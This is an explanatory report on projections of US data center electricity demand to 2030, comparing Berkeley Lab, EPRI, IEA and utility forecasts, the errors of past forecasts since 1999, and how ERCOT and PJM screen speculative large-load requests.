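| Grid Strategies, November 2025 | Utility forecasts, added up | All demand, US | Five-year peak growth of 24 GW as forecast in 2022 and 166 GW as forecast in 2025 | 2030 |

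EPRI's 2026 range is about 60% above its 2024 scenarios, and the highest 2024 result, 9% of US electricity, is now the low end of the range. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in announced projects, but its method also changed. The 2024 edition assumed growth rates of 3.7 to 15% a year, according to EPRI's announcement at the time, and did not count projects by stage.

The Berkeley and EPRI ranges overlap between 521 and 790 TWh, even though one team counted chips and the other counted buildings. Because both counts depend on the industry's plans, the overlap is good evidence that companies intend to install about as many chips as their buildings can hold, but weaker evidence that they will do so by 2030.

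The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the one from Smith and colleagues at Berkeley. The IEA expects world data center electricity use to grow by about 535 TWh by 2030, from about 415 TWh in 2024. If Smith and colleagues are right, the United States would account for 457 TWh of that increase, and use in the rest of the world would grow by only about 5% a year. More likely, the IEA still expects a much lower US figure.

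The projections differ partly because each team treats shortages differently. Smith and colleagues leave out future changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power. The IEA has kept its outlook to 2030 close to last year's despite booming investment, because it expects bottlenecks to hold construction back. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging among these bottlenecks. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. On this reading, the Berkeley figure estimates how much electricity the planned chips would use if all of them were delivered and had power, while the IEA figure allows for some chips that will not be delivered or will not have power.

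Percentages are also hard to compare because the studies use different national totals. Berkeley's upper bound, 843 TWh, is larger than EPRI's 790 TWh, but it is a smaller share of US electricity: 15.3% against 17%. Berkeley divides by a national total of roughly 5,500 TWh for 2030, taken from NERC, whereas EPRI's figures imply about 4,650 TWh. With EPRI's total, Berkeley's reference case would be 14% of US use instead of 11.8%.

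NERC's total may itself be too high. If NERC counts data centers as the Berkeley team does, its total implies that electricity use outside data centers will grow 24% between 2024 and 2030. Grid Strategies, which also adds up utility forecasts, projects that total US electricity use will grow 5.7% a year, while EPRI expects 3.6% even in its high scenario. Some of the supposed growth outside data centers could be data centers that utilities have forecast but the Berkeley team has not.

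Consumption also differs from demand on the grid because some operators will generate their own power. EPRI counts a data center's electricity whether it comes from a utility or an on-site generator. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

### Why nameplate capacity overstates use

Nameplate capacity is the largest computing load that a building's electrical equipment can serve. News reports usually quote this number, or the size of the grid connection. Actual use is lower because operators fill their sites gradually, keep spare equipment for reliability, and seldom run everything at once.

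Bessasparis and colleagues cite a finding by the California utility PG&E that its data centers' peaks averaged about 67% of nameplate capacity. In the meter data they examined from a major utility's territory, only two data centers had load factors above 90% of their reported peak, and fewer than half exceeded 80%. Many planners nonetheless assume that a data center will use more than 90% of the connection it requests.

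The gap is large for a single site. At 90%, a 1 GW data center uses 7.9 TWh a year. If its peak is 67% of nameplate and its load factor is 80%, it averages 0.54 GW and uses 4.7 TWh. (PG&E's average may include sites that are still filling up, so a planner who also applies a separate ramp-up discount could count the same shortfall twice.)

The same problem affects national totals. Berkeley's 649 TWh corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections if they run at 50% of capacity on average, as the team assumes, but 93 GW if they run at 80%.

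Forecasts in gigawatts are also hard to compare because some give average demand and others give peak demand or capacity. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives EPRI's 2030 range as 45 to 94 GW, close to the average draw implied by EPRI's terawatt-hour figures. McKinsey's 34 GW for 2025 is well above the Berkeley model's average of about 27 GW, so it probably describes peak demand or capacity. EPRI's 94 GW and McKinsey's 114 GW are therefore probably not directly comparable.

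### Which assumptions drive the spread

Smith and colleagues changed one assumption at a time and recalculated 2030 consumption. The row on cooling overhead simply rescales their result, and the last row compares EPRI's low and high scenarios.

| Assumption changed | Change | 2030 use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply, all accelerators | 15% fewer | 578 TWh | −11% |
| Chip supply, custom chips only | 15% more | 664 TWh | +2% |
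| Working life of AI servers | 4 years, not 5 | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Utilization and idle power of servers answering queries | 30% each, not 20% | 782 TWh | +21% |
| Cooling overhead | Stays at 1.45, does not fall to 1.36 | about 692 TWh | +7% |
| Share of projects completed (EPRI) | Low to high scenario | 380 to 790 TWh | +108% |

The assumption about how many planned data centers will be completed matters most. Utilities also have to make this assumption for their own territories, where a single campus can determine whether the forecast is accurate. Xie and colleagues point out that forecasting errors do not average out when large sites cluster at a few substations. EPRI expects data centers to use between 41 and 59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from more than 25% now, and a national figure would be little help in planning for that.

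Utilization and idle power have the largest single effect in the Berkeley model. The high case adds 133 TWh with no more servers and no larger grid connection. Companies size the systems that answer queries for peak use, so the servers do little at other times, though no published measurements confirm how little. Training utilization is better understood, and both the Berkeley team and Mughees and colleagues put it at around 80%.

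When shipments are growing fast, assuming a shorter working life for servers reduces the estimated number in use only slightly, because most of them are new. If shipments in five successive years are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million and servers last five years, 15 million are in use. Retiring them a year earlier removes only the oldest million, a 7% cut.

Gains in chip efficiency barely affect this model's projections. IDC forecasts high-end accelerators by the amount of silicon they contain, and power use rises with the amount of silicon. If a chip made in 2029 does twice as much work on the same silicon, the projected electricity use stays the same. Efficiency would reduce it only if companies responded by buying fewer chips. In a projection built on tasks, halving the energy per task halves the total unless people use AI more. This is the main point of disagreement between Koomey, who thinks efficiency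 could slow the growth, and forecasters who expect buyers to take every chip the factories can make. The second view is more plausible while chips are scarce, because chips that one buyer no longer needs will go to another.

Chip supply and data center completion also jointly limit demand, because chips need a powered building to run and a finished building uses little electricity without them. The scarcer of the two will cap demand in 2030, so a forecaster who varies one and holds the other fixed will overstate how high demand could go.

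### Why a scenario range is not a confidence interval

Neither EPRI nor the Berkeley team attaches a probability to its range, so these ranges are not like a 90% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that should capture the true value nine times out of ten. EPRI's 9% and 17% come from two sets of assumptions about completion, and the actual figure could fall outside that range.

Smith and colleagues describe their outer bounds as a "stress test." They reach 843 TWh by setting five inputs to their highest values together, and they consider it unlikely that everything would be at an extreme at once. If each input had an independent one-in-ten chance of being that high, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. The inputs are probably not independent, so the true chance is higher, but nobody has estimated it.

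The bounds are also uneven, at 20% below the reference case and 30% above it, because the team tested higher values but no lower ones for idle power and query utilization. It tested a higher idle power because industry experts had suggested one, and a higher query utilization because nobody has verifiable data on it. The wider upper range therefore does not mean that high outcomes are more likely.

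In another respect the range is too narrow, because it leaves out a fall in AI investment, a technical breakthrough and a shortage of grid power, any of which could push consumption below 521 TWh. E3 does model an "AI Bust" scenario, in which new infrastructure is underused.

Simulations like Georgia Power's produce probabilities, but these are only as accurate as the odds the utility gives each project, and they also depend on how closely the projects' outcomes are linked. Suppose 20 projects of 500 MW each have a 40% chance of opening. The expected load is 4 GW. If the projects are independent, the total will usually fall between 2 and 6 GW. If they all depend on the same AI boom, the total could be either zero or 10 GW, with the same expected value.

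### What public reporting would narrow the range

Measured electricity use would help most. If operators published each site's yearly consumption and peak demand alongside its installed computing capacity, analysts could see the combined effect of utilization, idle power and cooling, even if operators didn't disclose how busy their servers are. Data from a few dozen large AI sites would be enough to test whether Berkeley's 649 or 782 TWh is more accurate, and would replace the 50% guess about grid connections.

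Smith and colleagues have no data on how many custom chips go abroad, and they found reports of accelerators lasting anywhere from one year to more than five. Chip companies and their largest customers could help fill these gaps by reporting how many accelerators they install in the United States and when they retire them.

Utilities could publish what happened to past requests, by stage of planning, with duplicates removed. Bessasparis and colleagues note that data on completion rates are limited and that, before 2023, most grid authorities outside the main hubs did not track data centers separately. The yearly survey that EIA proposed in November could begin to fill these gaps if it collects consumption and peak demand for each site, though a survey of operating data centers cannot count projects that never open.

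## What happened to earlier projections of internet and data center electricity use

Forecasters have projected the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, and many of their target years have now passed. The early projections were far too high. In the 2010s, federal researchers expected electricity use by US data centers to stay about flat, but it more than doubled between 2018 and 2023.

### The 1999 claim that the internet would take half the grid

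In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming," by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills. Mills was also science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal group, the Western Fuels Association. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article with the letters and emails that followed it.

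Huber and Mills started from a single PC, which they assumed draws 1,000 watts with its peripherals and uses about 1,000 kWh a year at 12 hours a week. Those hours give only 624 kWh, but they thought that businesses used computers for longer. They then added the routers, servers and other equipment behind each PC to get 290 TWh for at least 100 million devices, or up to 2,900 kWh each. They gave no separate calculation for the share a decade later.

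Most of the inputs were too high. Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote to Forbes, with two co-signers, that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts and that the article's count of business PCs was twice the real number. In December, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (Koomey et al., 1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data where possible, which cut the estimate for the internet by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3%, including the electricity used to manufacture it, compared with Mills's 13%.

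Mills defended his figures before a House subcommittee in February 2000. He compared his method to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the hot dogs and soft drinks. He also argued that much of the new equipment was hidden in official statistics under "other," a category that covered more than 300 TWh a year in commercial buildings. Koomey replied that almost two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers.

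Koomey also checked Mills's claim against US electricity sales. If the internet had been adding demand as fast as Mills said, growth in sales should have sped up. Sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year after that, even though the economy was growing faster.

The 8% figure spread anyway. The journalist Robert Bryce reported in Interactive Week that George W. Bush had repeated it in a campaign speech in Michigan, and that investment banks and natural gas companies had used it in their reports.

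By 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity. That figure excludes PCs, phones and home networks, so it is not directly comparable to the 1999 forecast. But for the forecast to have been right, those devices would have had to use 24 times as much electricity as data centers did.

The forecast's growth rate was more plausible than its starting point. Huber and Mills put growth in total US electricity consumption at 3% a year. For the digital share to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, digital electricity use would have had to grow about 18% a year, the rate at which US data center electricity use grew from 2018 to 2023. Starting from Koomey's estimate of a 3% share, the same growth would have produced a share of about 12%.

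### The 2007 report to Congress

At the request of Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a much more careful projection. Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, used an early form of the equipment model that Berkeley Lab still runs. They estimated that data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice the 2000 level, and then projected two baselines to 2011:

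- **Historical trends:** energy use per server and the number of servers keep growing as they did from 2000 to 2006, and cooling and power equipment keep using as much electricity as the computers themselves. Data centers use 125 TWh in 2011.
- **Current efficiency trends:** cooling improves slightly, 15% of new volume servers (the cheapest and most common class) are energy-efficient models by 2011, and virtualization removes a few percent of the machines. Data centers use 107 TWh in 2011.

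Virtualization is software that lets one physical server do the work of several. Brown and colleagues knew that it was spreading. They cited the US Postal Service, which had eliminated 791 of its 895 physical servers, and IDC, which had cut its forecast of growth in standard server shipments by 2010 from 61% to 39%. They still assumed that virtualization would remove only about one server in fourteen by 2011.

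Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, a study for The New York Times, estimated that US data centers used 67 to 86 TWh in 2010, below the two EPA baselines of 96 and 109 TWh for that year. Koomey's worldwide estimate for 2010 was 203 to 272 TWh, below the 301 TWh implied by expectations from 2007.

Most of the error came from the number of servers. In early 2007 IDC expected 15.4 million volume servers in the United States in 2010, and the actual number was about 11.5 million. Koomey attributed the shortfall to the 2008 financial crisis and to virtualization. When he corrected the server counts and made a small allowance for better cooling, the 2007 projection fell from 108 to 86 TWh. His lower figure, 67 TWh, also assumes that electricity use per server stopped growing after 2005 and that cooling improved a little more. He had no measurements to show how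 far these changes had gone.

Brown and colleagues had also modeled how much electricity the industry could save by managing its equipment better, and actual use in 2010 fell close to one of those scenarios. Koomey called the match a coincidence, because the industry had bought fewer servers than expected and had not made all the scenario's improvements. Koomey's own earlier projection also depended on a server forecast. In 2008 he calculated that world use would grow 76% from 2005 to 2010 if IDC's forecast was correct and past trends continued, but his later midpoint estimate was 56%.

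### The decade when computing grew and electricity use did not

Koomey's 2011 study was a better guide to later electricity use. IDC's newer forecast showed almost no growth in the number of servers from 2010 to 2013, and Koomey inferred that electricity use would keep growing slowly. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) confirmed this in the laboratory's next full study, estimating that US data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. They projected another 4% increase by 2020, to 73 TWh.

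Several changes had held consumption down:

- Growth in server shipments fell from 15% a year in 2000–2005 to 5% in 2005–2010 and 3% after that. Nearly all of the growth after 2010 went to hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies run.
- Hyperscale operators keep their servers busier, so they need fewer machines for the same work.
- Servers drew less power when idle, and disk drives held more data for the same electricity.
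- Operators wasted less electricity on cooling, especially at the largest sites.

Berkeley Lab (2016) estimated the effect of efficiency gains by holding five efficiency measures at their 2010 levels and recalculating electricity use. Without further gains, US data centers would have needed about 620 TWh more over the decade, worth more than $60 billion. Actual and projected use was roughly 70 TWh a year, so the gains cut the decade's consumption nearly in half. The calculation leaves out the faster chips that the industry would have bought anyway.

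Other researchers projected world use by extrapolation, among them Andrae and Edler in 2015. Such projections often start from an estimate for one year and apply expected growth in data traffic, less an assumed gain in efficiency. Any error in these inputs compounds over time, as Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warn. Suppose that traffic grows 30% a year:

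- If the energy per unit of traffic falls 10% a year, electricity use grows 17% a year and reaches 4.8 times its starting level after ten years.
- If the energy per unit falls 22% a year, electricity use grows 1.4% a year and ends the decade 15% higher.

In a 2020 study in Science, Masanet and colleagues estimated data centers' electricity use by counting equipment instead of extrapolating from traffic. They found that data centers worldwide used almost the same amount of electricity in 2018 as in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown several-fold. This is strong evidence against extrapolating from traffic, at least for those years. But it doesn't show that electricity use will stay flat, and US consumption had already begun to climb before the period ended. Andrae and Edler's projections run to 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully.

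### The growth that the flat projection missed

In their 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues found that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth averaged 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. (The laboratory's 2026 edition lowers the recent figures slightly.)

The 2016 projection of 73 TWh for 2020 does not look bad if one compares only the totals. Actual use in 2020 was probably between 76 TWh, the 2018 figure, and 106 TWh, the result of steady 18% annual growth from 2018. That would make the projection between 4% and about 30% too low.

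But two errors in the 2016 projection partly canceled out. It put use in 2014 at 70 TWh, 12 TWh above Berkeley Lab's current estimate of 58 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2025). It then allowed for an increase of only 3 TWh over six years, while actual use rose by 18 TWh in the first four.

Berkeley Lab attributes the doubling of data center electricity use from 2017 to 2023 largely to AI servers. Servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators, became numerous enough to affect the national total in 2017. The 2016 study had sorted servers by size and price, and its projection did not account for GPU servers separately.

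Growth in conventional servers was also a cause. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers held 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI accelerators. The number of servers without accelerators therefore grew by more than 60% in six years. In 2016 the laboratory had expected the total number to grow 40% over the whole decade from 2010 to 2020. Part of the difference comes from operators keeping servers longer. The laboratory assumes an average life of 4.4 years until 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023.

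Some forecasts were still too low in 2023, after the AI boom had begun. Shehabi and colleagues cite a 2023 Boston Consulting Group projection that data centers' share of US electricity would triple from 2.5% to 7.5% by 2030. By the laboratory's estimate, the share was already 4.4% in 2023. The 7.5% projection could still prove right, but it is below the laboratory's current range, which starts at 9.5%.

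### Forecasts and outcomes

The ratio in this table is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a number above 1 means that the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Internet's share of US electricity at the time | 8% | about 1% | 8 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Share of all digital equipment at the time | 13% | about 3% | 4 |
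| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Share of all digital equipment within a decade | 50% | about 2% for data centers alone (2010) | no exact match |
| Brown and colleagues, current trends | US data centers, 2010 | 96 TWh | 67–86 TWh | 1.1–1.4 |
| Brown and colleagues, historical trends | US data centers, 2010 | 109 TWh | 67–86 TWh | 1.3–1.6 |
| Brown and colleagues, current trends | US data centers, 2011 | 107 TWh | about 68 TWh | 1.6 |
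| Brown and colleagues, historical trends | US data centers, 2011 | 125 TWh | about 68 TWh | 1.8 |
| Expectations in 2007, as Koomey reconstructs them | World data centers, 2010 | 301 TWh | 203–272 TWh | 1.1–1.5 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US data centers, 2020 | 73 TWh | 76–106 TWh | 0.7–0.96 |
| Berkeley Lab's 2016 trend, continued past its end date | US data centers, 2023 | about 75 TWh | 176 TWh | 0.4 |

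The 2011 outcome is interpolated from the 2016 study. The last row shows what planners would have projected if they had assumed that the flat trend would last three more years, though no one published that forecast.

The outcomes are also estimates. The laboratory cut its figure for 2014 by 17% between its 2016 and 2024 reports. If the same correction applies to 2011, the EPA's lower baseline was nearly twice the actual figure, not 1.6 times. The laboratory also produced the 2007 and 2016 forecasts and most of the outcome estimates, using similar methods and often IDC data, so an error common to the forecasts and outcomes would not show up in the ratios.

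### How utilities' forecasts of total demand compare

Utilities forecast the demand of all their customers, and their forecasts have more consistently been too high. The worst American case is still the Washington Public Power Supply System, which planned its nuclear plants for demand growth of 7% a year, enough to double demand in about ten years. If demand grows 2% a year instead, a ten-year forecast made at that rate is about 60% too high.

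Customers are still paying for the mistake. Bondholders, some of whom wanted a safe investment for their retirement savings, saw their bonds lose nearly 90% of their value soon after the 1983 default, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The settlements took another decade.

Forecasts in later utility plans were also usually too high, though nothing comparable to the Washington default followed. Shehabi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Carvallo and colleagues, which found that utilities consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. Koomey, Schmidt and Das found a similar pattern when they compared forecasts from 2009 to 2023. The bias lasted through years of slow growth, when planners who expected growth to return to normal were wrong every time.

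US electricity use has since begun to grow again. The Bulletin reports that it has risen more than 4% since November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years together. In 2000, Koomey could point to slowing national electricity sales as evidence against Mills. National electricity use now supports the claim that data centers are adding a lot of demand. By the Berkeley numbers, they used about 66 TWh more in 2025 than in 2023, equal to 1.6% of national consumption.

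### Whether the old causes of error still apply

A measurement error as large as the one in 1999 is unlikely now because many more people check the numbers. But how hard AI servers work is still unmeasured, and the first result since the 2024 report is a reason for caution. Smith and colleagues now estimate 192 TWh for 2024, which is at the low end of the range the laboratory published that December, mainly because counts of GPU shipments were lower.

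The risk of extrapolating growth applies in full to the later years of any projection, because chip orders cover two years at most. For 2030, Smith and colleagues extend the growth rates in IDC's server forecast, which ends in 2029. Their 2030 projection is more informed than the 1999 one, but its last few years still depend on a trend continuing.

**Server consolidation.** Virtualization saved so much because old servers drew nearly as much power when idle as when busy. Weighting busy and idle power by time gives the savings below. The figures for the older servers are invented, and the AI figures are the laboratory's:

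- Ten older servers run at 10% of capacity and draw 60% of maximum power when idle. Each averages 64%, or 6.4 servers' worth of power in total. Two servers running at 50% can do the same work for 1.6, a saving of **75%**.
- Five AI servers answer queries at 20% of capacity and draw 20% of maximum power when idle. Each averages 36%, or 1.8 in total. Two servers at 50% can do the work for 1.2, a saving of **33%**.

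Higher server utilization can still save electricity, but less than it once did, and only for the servers that answer queries, because those that train models already run at about 80%. The savings also depend on operators switching off or not buying the machines they no longer need. Operators did buy fewer in the 2000s, but while AI chips are scarce, they have more reason to use the freed machines for other work.

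In 2006, cooling and power equipment in data centers used as much electricity as the computers. Operators have already made most of the possible reductions in this overhead, and current projections assume further reductions. In the Berkeley reference case, data centers use 1.36 times as much electricity as their computers alone. If every site matched the best cloud facilities, where the ratio is about 1.1, the projection for 2030 would fall from 649 to about 525 TWh, but consumption would still grow.

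Moving a company's servers from an office closet to an efficient large cloud data center saves electricity only once. Little of this saving remains for AI, because the newest AI systems come as whole racks with shared power and cooling, and operators usually install them at large sites from the start.

The 2016 study missed the effect of AI servers, a new kind of hardware that later models count explicitly. But the data behind the 2024 report covered only GPUs and left out custom AI chips, which made up 27% of the about seven million accelerators shipped that year. Future projections could miss another device that uses a lot of power, or a more energy-efficient way of doing the same computing.

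Apart from extrapolation, the causes that made past forecasts too high are mostly weaker now, which is a reason not to expect a repeat of the 2010s. Current projections could still be too high, because a fall in AI investment could reduce server purchases as the 2008 crisis did, but on a larger scale.

### How much weight past errors can bear

Past errors do not justify cutting every forecast by a fixed percentage. Specialist forecasts of data center use were too high by up to a factor of 1.8 and, within their own time horizon, too low by up to a factor of about 1.4. A regulator who had learned from 1999 and 2007 to cut every forecast by a third would have made the 2016 projection, which was already too low, less accurate.

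Slides by the laboratory's researchers, published by the Environmental Law Institute, pair each report with the question it left open. In 2007 the question was whether electricity use would double again by 2011, and in 2016 it was whether use would stay flat to 2020. Both times the trend was about to change. Forecasters were reasonably good at describing current trends but poor at predicting when they would end.

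If the pattern holds, today's projections are more likely to be too high than too low, because they come in the middle of a surge. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of two turning points, one of which followed a financial crisis unrelated to computers. The surge could also continue for several more years before slowing, as the growth of the early 2000s did, so a forecast for 2030 could still be right.

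The size of past errors is a better guide to current projections than their direction. Applying the 2007 and 2016 errors to the Berkeley reference case of 649 TWh gives a range of roughly 400 to 940 TWh for 2030, wider than the laboratory's own range of 521 to 843 TWh. This is a rough check rather than a forecast, because it is based on only two cases.

It is easier to justify starting out skeptical of utilities' own forecasts, because they have a longer history of being too high. But that history mostly covers households, shops and factories whose demand changed slowly, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for a customer that can add a gigawatt in three years.

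These errors are expensive because power infrastructure takes years to build. According to the Bulletin, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, a long transmission line takes more than ten, and the most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. Chip orders don't extend even four years ahead, so a utility that starts a gas plant now is relying on the later part of the forecast, which has been the least reliable.

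## How many of the requested data centers get built

When a utility expects a new gigawatt customer, its evidence is often just a request for a grid connection. News reports use "data center demand" for three different quantities:

- **Requested load** is what developers ask utilities to supply.
- **Contracted load** is what customers have signed for, usually with money at stake.
- **Metered load** is what finished sites draw from the grid.

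Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW data center and applies to three utilities, which adds 900 MW to requested load. The developer signs with one utility, which adds 300 MW to contracted load. Two years later the building is half full and draws 150 MW. All three figures are correct, although the requested load is six times the actual draw.

### Why a request costs so little

Duplicate requests come from speculators as well as from developers looking for a site. *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem* (Kelly-Detwiler, 2025), an opinion column by an energy consultant, describes speculators who buy land, request a connection and hope to sell the project. Both groups apply to several utilities in several states. The column quotes a report that calls this a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy." In the same report, a former senior director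 at Google says there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers, though this is a personal judgment rather than a count.

In a hypothetical case where a grid connection adds $50 million to a site's value, a request that costs $100,000 is worth filing if the chance of getting the connection is better than 1 in 500. If the utility requires a nonrefundable $10 million deposit, the chance has to be better than 1 in 5.

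Power plant developers behaved the same way for years. Kelly-Detwiler notes that only 19% of the projects that asked to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2018 were delivering power by the end of 2023. FERC, the federal regulator, then began requiring deposits and penalizing developers who withdrew.

Texas and the grid operator PJM now have rules to help identify duplicate requests. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes developers disclose similar requests, but only those elsewhere in Texas. Since July 2026, PJM has told utilities to ask their large customers whether they have applied elsewhere. Both rules depend on developers answering truthfully.

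### The 368 GW forecast in Texas

On April 15, 2026, ERCOT (2026) filed a preliminary forecast in which peak demand in its region reaches 367.8 GW by 2032. The record at the time was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. Rules that followed from a state law required the filing, and ERCOT based it partly on what utilities reported about their large customers. According to ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026), the forecast without those customers is about 111 GW. The large customers reported by utilities account for the other 256 GW, or 70% of the total.

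When ERCOT published the forecast, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said ERCOT believed it to be "higher than expected future load growth," and the press release added that it was "not a prediction of what will be built." The forecast was high even for its first year. It gave 112 GW for summer 2026, then only months away, while ERCOT was telling regulators to expect between 90.5 and 98 GW, according to Utility Dive.

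The list of requests behind the forecast was mostly at an early stage. That month ERCOT (2026) sorted it as follows:

| Stage of request, April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Next set of requirements met | 22 | 4.9% |
| Approved to connect, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **445.8** | |

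The operating figure adds up each site's highest draw to date. Most of the requests are for later years, so 1.3% is not their success rate. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that developers filed 225 new requests in 2025, in a system built for 40 to 50 projects.

ERCOT has better evidence on older requests. Its *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) found that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. It also found that, among projects backed by a utility officer's letter but no signed contract, 55.4% of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025. ERCOT's transmission planners applied both percentages to uncontracted data centers, so a 100 MW request counted as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498, or about 28 MW. They counted contracted projects in full. These adjustments produced a peak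 of about 159 GW for 2031 in ERCOT's *2025 RTP Assumptions* (2025).

The discounts may be too large for later years because both are based on new sites. Some of these sites are behind schedule and others are still installing servers, so they will draw more power over time.

In May 2026, ERCOT offered regulators two ways to fix the new forecast (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). One was to update the look-back using computing projects that had been due to connect by March 1, 2026. The other, which ERCOT preferred, was to count only projects that qualify as firm in a new joint study called Batch Zero. The Public Utility Commission of Texas chose Batch Zero in June. ERCOT (2026) wrote in its newsletter that few stakeholders had considered the 368 GW figure credible for planning.

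Batch Zero covers requests of 75 MW or more. A project qualifies as "base load," which gets its full allocation without another study, only if it is mature and fully studied. A less advanced project can enter the study, which will decide how much power the grid can reliably give it. ERCOT defers the rest. In August Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave lawmakers a preliminary count of 498 GW across 688 projects:

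- 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 20 GW dropped out because the developer sent no technical model by the deadline.
- 114 GW could enter the study.
- 65 GW could count as base load, and ERCOT had still to classify another 25 GW.

So paperwork alone removed 59% of the requested load, which was less than ERCOT had expected. In June ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify in some form, but the preliminary count was about 205 GW. Adding the base load to ERCOT's 111 GW gives a rough 2032 peak of 176 GW, or 201 GW if all the unclassified load counts. That is about half the April figure but still more than twice the record.

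Many of these projects qualified just by having their developers attest that they had ordered equipment, hired a contractor or found a customer. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the process, and ERCOT (2026) has stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 MW or more in the meantime. It is asking utilities about each project and inspecting some sites, and it may ask for purchase orders, contracts and bank statements. Projects that fail the audit or don't answer lose their place. Of the 290 technical models that ERCOT had already reviewed, about 18% were acceptable on first reading. ERCOT will report the audit's results on December 10 and has postponed the revised forecast until it decides which projects count.

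### How PJM screens large loads

PJM keeps no list of data center requests. Each utility tells PJM how much large load to expect in its territory, and PJM adds these estimates to a statistical forecast based on weather, the economy and how people use electricity. Until 2025, PJM changed the utilities' numbers very little, according to Kelly-Detwiler.

In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, added up the load that utilities wanted PJM to include in its 2026 forecast (*Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, 2025). The total was 32 GW for 2028 and 60 GW for 2030, compared with 19 GW and 33 GW in PJM's January 2025 forecast. The office objected that each utility used its own standard for which projects to count.

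The advocate also argued that companies were not spending enough to build these data centers. It estimated that the 2028 load would cost more than $1 trillion, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, while the largest AI companies were on track to spend about $325 billion nationwide in 2025. This overstates the shortfall, because the 32 GW seems to include data centers that were already running, about 8 GW by PJM's readings. The other 24 GW would cost about $720 billion, or $240 billion a year over three years. That is still three-quarters of what those companies were on track to spend nationwide in 2025, in a region with a fifth of the country's population. But spending has risen steeply since then, and PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, the densest cluster of data centers in the country.

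PJM's review that autumn put data center growth at up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, according to its *Planning*. Adding the 8 GW already running gives a total of up to about 38 GW, a little under two-thirds of the 60 GW the utilities had submitted.

The screening behind the January 2026 forecast works by date. For the next three years PJM counts a project only if the customer has an agreement to take electric service or a commitment to pay for construction. PJM calls these projects "firm." It can still count a later project without such papers, but scales it down by the chance that it will be finished. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* gives the changes from the previous year's forecast:

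| Summer peak | Change | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −2,564 MW | −1.6% |
| 2028 | −4,414 MW | −2.6% |
| 2031 | −1,630 MW | −0.8% |

Large loads account for less than half of the 2026 cut, 0.7 of the 1.6 percentage points. A weaker economic outlook accounts for another 0.5 points and slower electric vehicle sales for 0.1. PJM meanwhile raised its ten-year growth forecast from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which puts the summer peak at about 222 GW in 2036.

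Analysts disagree about what the cuts mean. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the free-market think tank R Street, treats them as a sign that the check on financial commitment works. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that the revisions reflected "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand," according to Utility Dive. The forecast can't show which reading is right, because when a customer shows no commitment, PJM moves the project's opening date out of the three-year window. Delayed projects and projects that will never be built are therefore both removed from the near years and included in later ones, with their demand discounted.

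The following autumn, the utilities also cut their large-load forecasts. Under PJM's new template, utilities report each project's contract status, and they had to let their state regulators comment before submitting anything (PJM, 2026). Twelve utilities presented their figures on September 29. By early November, their cuts were large enough that PJM's planned emergency purchase of new power supply could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

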